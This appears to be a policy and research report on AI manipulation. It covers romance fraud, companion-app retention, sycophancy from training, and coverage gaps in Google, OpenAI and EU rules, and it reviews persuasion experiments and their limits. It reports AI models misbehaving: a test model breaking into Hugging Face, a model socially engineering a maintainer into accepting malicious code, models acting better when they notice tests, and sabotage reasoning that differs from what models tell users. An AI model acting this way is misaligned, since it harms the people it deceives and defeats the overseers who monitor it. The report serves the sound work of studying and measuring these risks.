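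A clearly labelled chatbot that answers questions about a church's beliefs on its website is a borderline case. It would become a recruiter in this sense if the church told it to hold back the stranger doctrines until a visitor had made friends, as Chris Edwards's hosts did. The best time to interrupt recruitment is before the newcomer depends on the group. A chatbot can't house anyone, so people have to take over at some point. A newcomer who learns the group's name and demands at that point can still leave without losing much.

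### Products and rewards

A companion app is built to hold its users if its maker chose or kept a feature because it makes the app harder to stop using. Outsiders seldom know why a company kept a feature. The audit by De Freitas and colleagues of how companion apps reply to farewells is the best evidence of what such products do, but it couldn't establish that any company had planned the replies.

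Television writers end episodes on cliffhangers for much the same reason, and few people call that manipulation. A chatbot's promise of "one more thing" is closer to manipulation because it answers a particular person who has just said goodbye. The company can most easily remove such replies before release, and one of the six apps in the audit didn't use them. Anyone can check for them by opening an app, saying goodbye and reading the reply, so a regulator wouldn't need the company's internal documents.

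Manipulation counts as a side effect of training if nobody intended it and it weakens when the developer changes the reward. The clearest evidence comes from experiments by Williams and colleagues, who controlled the reward and watched the behaviour appear. The April 2025 ChatGPT update is the best-known case in a released product, although OpenAI never published a test that isolated the cause. The developer can stop this kind of manipulation between training and release if its tests include the kind of user who triggers it.

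If a company discovers the side effect and keeps it because usage has gone up, the effect is no longer accidental. The product then belongs with those built to retain their users, even though the model's replies may not have changed.

### Escalation, and aims of the model's own

In mutual escalation, the user and the assistant build on each other's messages until both are expressing something that neither began with. One could distinguish this from a side effect of training by giving the user's latest claim to the same model in a new conversation. If the model endorses the claim at once, its training is probably the cause. If it objects, the long conversation caused much of the effect. Many cases will involve both, since a model that agrees slightly too readily adds to each round of escalation.

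The 19 sets of chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected show the process most clearly, but they include none from comparable users who came to no harm. A novelist who develops a conspiracy with a chatbot for a thriller might produce almost the same text as a user who was harmed. The text alone may not show the difference, which is whether the person still believes in the conspiracy after the chat ends.

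Escalation is easiest to interrupt before the belief has settled. A friend can interrupt it, and perhaps so could a second model that reads the conversation without taking part. Starting a new chat should also help, but some users in Moore's study pasted in text meant to bring "their" chatbot back.

A model would be pursuing its own aim if, without instructions, it manipulated different people towards the same result and kept doing so even when this lost it approval. None of the cases meets that test. The therapy model in Williams's experiments sometimes wrote in its reasoning about misleading a user, but its behaviour followed the reward. A companion character that begs a user not to delete it is a borderline case, because the model may only be continuing a kind of story common in its training data.

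Models have taken drastic steps that their developers did not want. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing in 2026. This attack on computers doesn't show that a model would manipulate people for months to reach some goal. If one did, its developer could interrupt it by monitoring what it does and restricting whom it can contact. This would be harder if the model had won over the people monitoring it.

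### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Several AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The current wording comes from version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this was still the newest edition in late September.

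A model reaches the threshold if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations. These changes must also be reasonably likely to cause additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage.

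Google classes manipulation as a misuse risk, meaning that a "threat actor" uses the model to cause harm. This fits fraudsters and recruiters. It doesn't obviously fit the maker of a companion app, and when flattery arises from training or escalation there is no threat actor. Google describes the ability without mentioning anyone's intentions, so a test for it could still reveal a model that would be dangerous by accident. But the safeguards that follow, such as verifying users and closing suspicious accounts, are mostly for stopping people who mean harm.

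Scale is another limit. The April version added a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but less than severe. Google set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for misalignment, but none for manipulation. A model that helped to ruin a few thousand people, one at a time, might therefore never reach a threshold. However, Google says its other safety practices deal with less severe risks.

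Google's threshold for misalignment applies to models that could get around basic oversight and significantly undermine human control. A model could do this by persuading a supervisor to switch off a safeguard, but Google does not mention this tactic. Its framework therefore only partly covers models with their own aims.

Google recommends moderate protection against theft for models that reach the manipulation threshold. It argues that manipulation does its harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Romance fraud is slow, taking weeks or months, but society's ability to defend itself is less reassuring for individuals. Most of Whitty's interviewees carried on after a friend or relative told them they were dealing with a fraud.

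Google also considers what other companies' models can do. If similar models are available with weaker safeguards, it may judge that releasing its own adds little risk. By that reasoning, safeguards on commercial models matter less when criminals can use open ones. The dating-app studio used a commercial model anyway, which suggests that criminals also care about convenience and quality.

Google still treats manipulation as misuse. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which covers its newest model, assesses manipulation in the same part as weapons and cyberattacks, and puts loss of control in another. Similarly, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes harmful manipulation in its assessment of "dual-use" capabilities, which people can use for good or harm. Moore's team found that the same model often joined in with users' delusions. Nobody had asked it to manipulate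 anyone, so an assessment of what a malicious user could do with it might not detect this.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, along with cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. Version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also omits persuasion from its five "research categories", the abilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet track.

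The new version requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Romance fraud losses in complaints to the FBI for 2025 were under $1 billion. Adding all the cryptocurrency investment fraud brings the total to about $8 billion, still less than a tenth of $100 billion.

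Romance fraud would probably fail other criteria as well. It existed long before language models, though "net new" also covers an old harm that AI makes possible at a new scale or cost, and AI might do that by making conversation cheap. The harm builds up over months, so someone could in principle step in. A criterion that requires sudden or irreversible harm suits a biological weapon but tends to exclude manipulation, because long manipulation works by never producing a moment that looks like an emergency.

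OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the change, says the company will instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (the document describing how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Those investigations produced the evidence on scam networks in Cambodia, so the company has not ignored fraud. But the framework is what commits OpenAI to holding back a dangerous model until it has adequate safeguards, and persuasion no longer triggers that commitment.

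Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal at the time. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, complained instead that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. This matters for manipulation because a model that passed its tests as a general assistant might behave differently after further training as a companion.

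The framework still covers some manipulation under other names. Its research category for long-range autonomy includes "successful social engineering attacks", which means tricking people into giving access or information. Another research category covers models that deceive people or otherwise act to undermine safeguards. Both concern a model that acts without direction or against its overseers. The framework therefore gives some attention to the rarest of the six categories but omits the common ones.

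In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would update the framework again after the Hugging Face break-in and signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. The announcement covers monitoring, alignment and security, but does not mention persuasion.

### European law and the code of practice

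The European Union's AI Act covers more of the six categories than either company's framework. It bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques when they have caused significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. That ban doesn't list loneliness or bereavement, although a lawyer might argue that they are part of a person's social situation.

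In practice, the AI Act's ban matters most to companies, because fraudsters who ignore the law against theft won't be deterred by it. A companion app that kept users from sleep or from their families might break the ban if the harm was serious enough, but one that kept them a few extra minutes after they said goodbye almost certainly wouldn't. It is less clear whether the ban covers side effects of training, because there is an exception for incidental effects when a company has taken suitable precautions. A company that had never tested for sycophancy would find it harder to rely on that exception in 2026 than in early 2025.

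The ban is hard to apply to mutual escalation. A court would have to identify a manipulative technique in a conversation that the user had helped to steer, and then decide whether the technique had caused the harm. The evidence on chatbots and psychosis is not yet sufficient to establish causation for most individuals.

The EU also has a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they meet some of the Act's other obligations. Its safety chapter is voluntary and applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, according to its chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers who follow it must always assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must then reduce each risk to an acceptable level. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, points out that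 they must also write scenarios of how each risk could come about.

Manipulation thus has a firmer place in the code than in OpenAI's framework. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. That definition fits a propaganda campaign better than the manipulation of one person in a private conversation, although thousands of such conversations might add up to a large population.

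The table shows how the six categories fit these four sets of rules. The entries are interpretations of the texts, and no court or regulator has confirmed them.

| Category | Google's framework | OpenAI's framework | AI Act's bans | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster's instrument | At severe scale | No | If the harm is significant | At large scale |
| A recruiter for a group or cause | At severe scale | No | If the harm is significant | At large scale |
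| A product built to hold its users | No | No | If the harm is significant | Unlikely |
| A side effect of training | No | No | Possibly | Possibly, as a further risk |
| Mutual escalation | No | No | Doubtful | Possibly, as a further risk |
| A model pursuing an aim of its own | Partly | Partly | Doubtful | Yes, as loss of control |

The "further risks" in the code are those a developer identifies for itself, including risks to public health. Delusions that spread among a chatbot's users could qualify, but the developer would have to decide to look for them.

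The code also applies to model developers, but much of the manipulation depends on what people build with the models. It usually wouldn't cover a small firm that uses an existing model to build a chatbot that acts like a possessive boyfriend. It also might not cover the medium-sized open models that carried out simulated romance scams in *Cheap Date?*, because they are not among the most advanced.

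## What tests of AI manipulation can and cannot show

Google's manipulation threshold and the EU code are both based on the assumption that developers can measure how manipulative a model is. They can run experiments with people, have the model talk to simulated users while another program grades it, or monitor what happens after release. No experiment has come close to reproducing Jean Booth's eight months with Donnie, mostly for good ethical reasons.

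### Google DeepMind's experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The experiments tested Gemini 3 Pro, and Google included some of the results in its safety documents for that model.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the experiment, the opinion was about a public policy, how to divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two invented health supplements they preferred. About a third then read cards that argued for one side. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. Half of these people talked to a version instructed to use manipulative tactics, and the other half to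 a version instructed not to deceive anyone or invent facts. At the end, participants could back their opinion with a bonus of about $3 or less.

The table gives percentages calculated from the researchers' counts. The first three rows include only people who began on the opposite side.

| Outcome | Cards | Model told not to deceive | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides: finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
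| Changed sides: policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides: health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money: finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money: policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money: health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In finance, the odds that someone would change sides were 3.4 times as high with the model told to manipulate as with the cards. They were 2.1 times as high in policy and 1.4 times as high in health. The model had much less effect on what people did with their money, and that effect was statistically significant only in finance. Results differed between India and the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so findings from one country may not apply in another.

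Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often the model tried to manipulate people. An automatic grader searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and making people doubt their own perception. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8 percent of replies from the version without that instruction. Yet the two versions changed people's views on policy about equally often. A developer who counted only attempts would have expected a much larger difference in their effect.

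People were less likely to adopt the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged a group or cast doubt on other sources. Guilt may put people off, but the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the researchers didn't assign the tactics at random.

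The near-tie on policy raises the harder question of whether the experiment measured manipulation at all. The version told not to deceive still had a hidden goal, which many people would object to, but otherwise it may have mostly just argued its case. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy".

### Political persuasion

Studies of persuasion are larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in one of the experiments still showed 36 to 42 percent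 of the original effect.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Giving the model personal details about the participant added less than half a point to the shift on average.

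That last result shouldn't reassure anyone about romance fraud. The personal details were things like age, party and the participant's stated opinion on the issue. Donnie used Booth's past trauma against her, and no experiment of this type has tested that kind of personalisation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people over 18,978 conversations. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions and had time to prepare and cash prizes to win. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Software used for romance fraud has to write that way to pass as a person, so it may lose this advantage.

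Another of these experiments let participants give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered people a new £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either. AI's effect on opinions lasted only a little better, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

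Getting someone to act may also take different skills from changing their opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) studied 14,779 people and found no evidence of a correlation between the two. Providing information changed attitudes, but there was no sign that it drove actions such as signing a petition. A model's score on an opinion test may therefore be a poor guide to whether it could get someone to send money.

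### Talking people into and out of conspiracy theories

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with AI had lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories, and they checked again after two months. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended this to theories about events still unfolding. But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello and others, 2026) shows that a model can also increase people's belief in conspiracy theories.

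Someone who gives up a false belief because of good evidence and someone who adopts one because of invented evidence could both move 15 points on a belief scale. A test that records only belief before and after a conversation would treat the two alike. To tell manipulation from persuasion, researchers also have to examine what the model said and whether it was true.

Asking participants whether they were deceived isn't enough to detect manipulation. In the experiments with debaters and fundraisers, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt that the persuader had lied. This weakens a common way of separating persuasion from manipulation. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, but few people can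 check several dozen claims during a 14-minute chat.

### Simulated users and automated graders

A simulated user is a language model given a description of a person to play. It exchanges messages with the model under test, and a third model, the grader, marks each reply against written definitions and examples. These tests cost little and can't hurt anyone, so a developer can run thousands of conversations before each release.

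Akbulut and colleagues used both simulated and real people, so the two can be compared. Their simulated users differed in how much they knew about the subject and how strongly they resisted advice.

| Replies with at least one manipulative tactic | Real people | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Model told to manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Model told not to deceive | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Model told to help the user decide | not tested | 1.9% |

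The simulation ranked the two persuading versions correctly but more than doubled both rates. The researchers think the simulated users behaved differently from real ones. They could also give the model more adversarial instructions when no real person would read its replies. Simulations like this seem useful for comparing two versions of a model, but not for estimating how often either would manipulate the public. They also can't show whether manipulation would succeed with real people.

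The grader needs checking too. It agreed with outside experts 94.8 percent of the time on clear examples. On harder examples, which an earlier version of the grader had flagged, its agreement with two people fell to 57.3 percent.

People did no better on the hard cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between experts and the grader was 0.15 on a small sample, and agreement between experts and laypeople was −0.046. Even 0.15 is barely better than chance, though the researchers may be right to take the difference as a sign that the grader is closer to expert opinion than laypeople are. A grader like this can probably recognise a blatant guilt trip, but nobody seems able to judge the subtle cases consistently, and these include much of romance fraud.

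Simulations are more realistic when they start from what real people say. RealityTest, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), checks whether a model admits to being an AI. It is based on the ways real users try to find out, in five languages and in both text and speech.

### What a provider can see

After release, a company can watch real conversations. It can see the standing instructions a business has written, the messages on its own service and how many conversations each customer is running. This is how Anthropic found the fake dating apps. But the company can't see messages sent on other services or to models that people run on their own computers. If a scam worker pastes in only the victim's last message, the company sees only that. It also rarely learns what happened next, such as whether the victim paid.

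Even when everything relevant is visible, manipulation is rare enough to make alerts unreliable. Suppose that 1 conversation in 2,000 is fraudulent, and that a detector catches 95 percent of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones. This is what would happen with 200,000 conversations:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 1,999 | 197,901 | 199,900 |

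Of the detector's 2,094 alerts, 95 (about 4.5 percent) are correct, and the rest flag honest conversations. For half of its alerts to be correct, it would have to flag only about one in every 2,100 honest conversations.

Whether 4.5 percent is good enough depends on what the company does with an alert. A short reminder about common scams would do little harm to the 1,999 honest users, but closing their accounts would be indefensible. Having an employee read their conversations falls somewhere in between, since many would be private ones between couples.

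A second, equally accurate detector would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, leaving about 90 true alerts and 20 false ones. But two programs that read the same affectionate messages will probably make many of the same mistakes. A different kind of evidence is more useful, such as a sign that the user is about to pay someone for the first time.

### Minutes instead of months

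Most of these experiments lasted only minutes, while romance fraud takes weeks or months. The effects that Hackenburg's team measured faded, but nobody followed up those conversations, whereas Donnie wrote again every day. The researchers say they don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effects or add to them. The seven-day trial by Gressel's team and the month-long companionship trials came closer to real use, but none tested exploitation over months.

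Short tests also tend to examine messages one at a time. None of the eight tactics in Google DeepMind's list covers a love poem or a question about someone's childhood. The list includes false promises, but a grader can't tell from one message that a promise to meet in June is false. The grader could therefore miss two months of grooming and flag only the emergency at the end.

Even with better grading, ethics would limit what experiments can test. Google DeepMind used invented funds and supplements, staked only small bonuses and explained everything to participants afterwards. Researchers can't ethically take someone's savings or persuade a lonely participant to stop speaking to her sister. Experiments can therefore measure small payments and changes of opinion, but not the loss of savings and relationships that matters most in romance fraud and cult recruitment. People may also be far more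 careful with their pensions than with a dollar they risk on a chatbot's advice.

### The few who are most susceptible

Suppose a form of manipulation seriously harms 1 percent of the people exposed to it. The chance that a test with 100 participants includes none of them is

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37.

If an AI manipulates one in every 100 people who use it, more than a third of tests with 100 participants would find no cases. A researcher would need about 300 participants for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the financial and emotional decisions of 233 people in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Even if all 233 had used the harmful version of the AI, a study of that size would have had about a 10 percent chance of missing an effect this rare.

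A single case of harm is also weak evidence that a chatbot caused it, because some people come to harm without using one. If the harm occurred in 1 percent of people exposed to the chatbot and 0.1 percent of a comparison group, researchers would need more than 1,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Large samples don't solve the problem if researchers report only averages. If a conversation moves one person in 100 by 50 points and has no effect on the other 99, the average change is half a point. The comparison between AI and elite debaters had a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, which would have hidden an effect of that size. Hackenburg's team did look at 49 subgroups, defined by things like age and politics, and AI had a clear advantage in 45. But these groups are broad, and the people most at risk may be a small minority in each.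 In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model that targeted 2 percent of its users looked fine on the standard tests for the same reason.

Participants in these studies also differ from the people scammers pursue. They volunteered, expected to talk to a stranger and were paid to finish, so they are easier to reach than the public, most of whom would ignore a stranger's message. But the people who remain after a scam compound has filtered its targets are probably much easier to exploit than the average volunteer. An experiment could therefore overestimate how often a first message succeeds and underestimate the danger to someone who has been replying for a month.

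### Refusals and well-behaved models

A model that refuses to manipulate people may still be able to do it. Gemini had weak results on health, where participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive than in finance. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safeguards on health were partly responsible. If they are right, these results don't show what a similar model could do for someone who had removed the safeguards.

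A model can be made more dangerous without removing its safeguards. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A second program, trained on earlier conversations, then picked the reply most likely to change the participant's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of a version of GPT-4o from the previous year.

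Models may also behave differently when they notice a test. AISI calls this an important limitation of its own work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined how well four models could tell a test from real use and how readily they did so. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind study, planted opportunities for misbehaviour in real software projects. Models that recognised the test usually behaved better, though some still misbehaved. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive model could look harmless in tests and act differently after release.

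This research is mostly about sabotage, and nobody seems to have measured how much test awareness affects tests of manipulation. It could matter even when a model isn't trying to deceive its testers. A simulated user who says in his first message that he is lonely, gullible and about to empty his savings account is easy to recognize as part of a test, and a model may have learned to respond carefully to anything that looks like a test.

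Developers can look for this by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it replies. In one test, AISI gave models a history in which they had already begun to sabotage some work. In 65 percent of the cases where Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning did not match what it told users, compared with 5 to 8 percent for two other Anthropic models. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor a model's reasoning are weakening. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring methods are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

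Manipulation can also appear in a test of something else. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that was trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge in the summer of 2026. Without permission or instructions to do so, it used social engineering on a real person, the maintainer of an open-source project, to try to get them to accept malicious code. The model was pursuing its assigned task, so this isn't evidence that it had an aim of its own. But a test that only asks models to argue about policy would not have revealed this manipulation.

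### Better designs and what they would cost

The most obvious improvement is a longer trial. Researchers could randomly assign several thousand people to different versions of a chatbot for six months and follow everyone, including those who dropped out. They could ask about opinions and also record how often participants saw friends, whether they hid the conversations from anyone, and how they reacted when the chatbot contradicted them. An independent board could stop the trial if one group began to do badly.

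The case for such a trial is that companies already expose millions of people to chatbots for years, with no comparison group and often no one checking for harm. Trial participants would at least have agreed to take part and would be monitored. The case against is that six months is long enough to form a real attachment, which the researchers would then have to break. Participants also can't fully consent to manipulation in advance, because knowing what to expect would compromise the test. This last objection seems decisive against assigning anyone to a chatbot designed to exploit them, but much weaker against comparing versions already on the market.

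A safer design would have a companion app remove guilt-inducing goodbyes for a random half of its existing users and measure whether they slept more, spent less or saw more of their friends than the other half. Nobody would face more manipulation than before. But some users would lose behavior they had grown fond of in their companion, and Replika's users grieved when the company removed a feature. The company would also have to publish a result that might cost it money, so the design works best if outsiders run the analysis.

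Researchers could also recruit the people most at risk, such as the recently bereaved or previous victims of fraud. Their results would be far more relevant than those of average volunteers, but an experiment could also hurt them most. Researchers could get around this by testing protection instead of harm. Costello's work suggests that a conversation with AI can weaken a false belief while events are still unfolding. A bank or a victims' charity could offer such a conversation, in addition to its usual help, to a random selection of the people who seem to be in the middle of a romance fraud. The comparison group would still go without something that might have saved their money. That is easier to justify while nobody knows whether the conversation works, and Booth's many warnings are a reason to doubt that it would.

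Evaluators have to test a model with its safeguards removed to measure its ability to manipulate as well as its willingness. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators also need access to a model's internal workings to detect awareness of being tested that doesn't appear in its output. Developers have reason to hesitate, because more access increases the risk that a dangerous model or a trade secret will leak.

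The results can also be dangerous. Hackenburg's team made a small model more persuasive by using conversations labelled with how far they changed someone's mind. AISI therefore withholds most of the transcripts from the experiments with debaters and fundraisers, which also contain personal information. Outside researchers can check the statistics but not most of what the models said. Letting approved researchers read the transcripts on a secure computer would be a reasonable compromise, though the public would still have to rely on what a small group reported.
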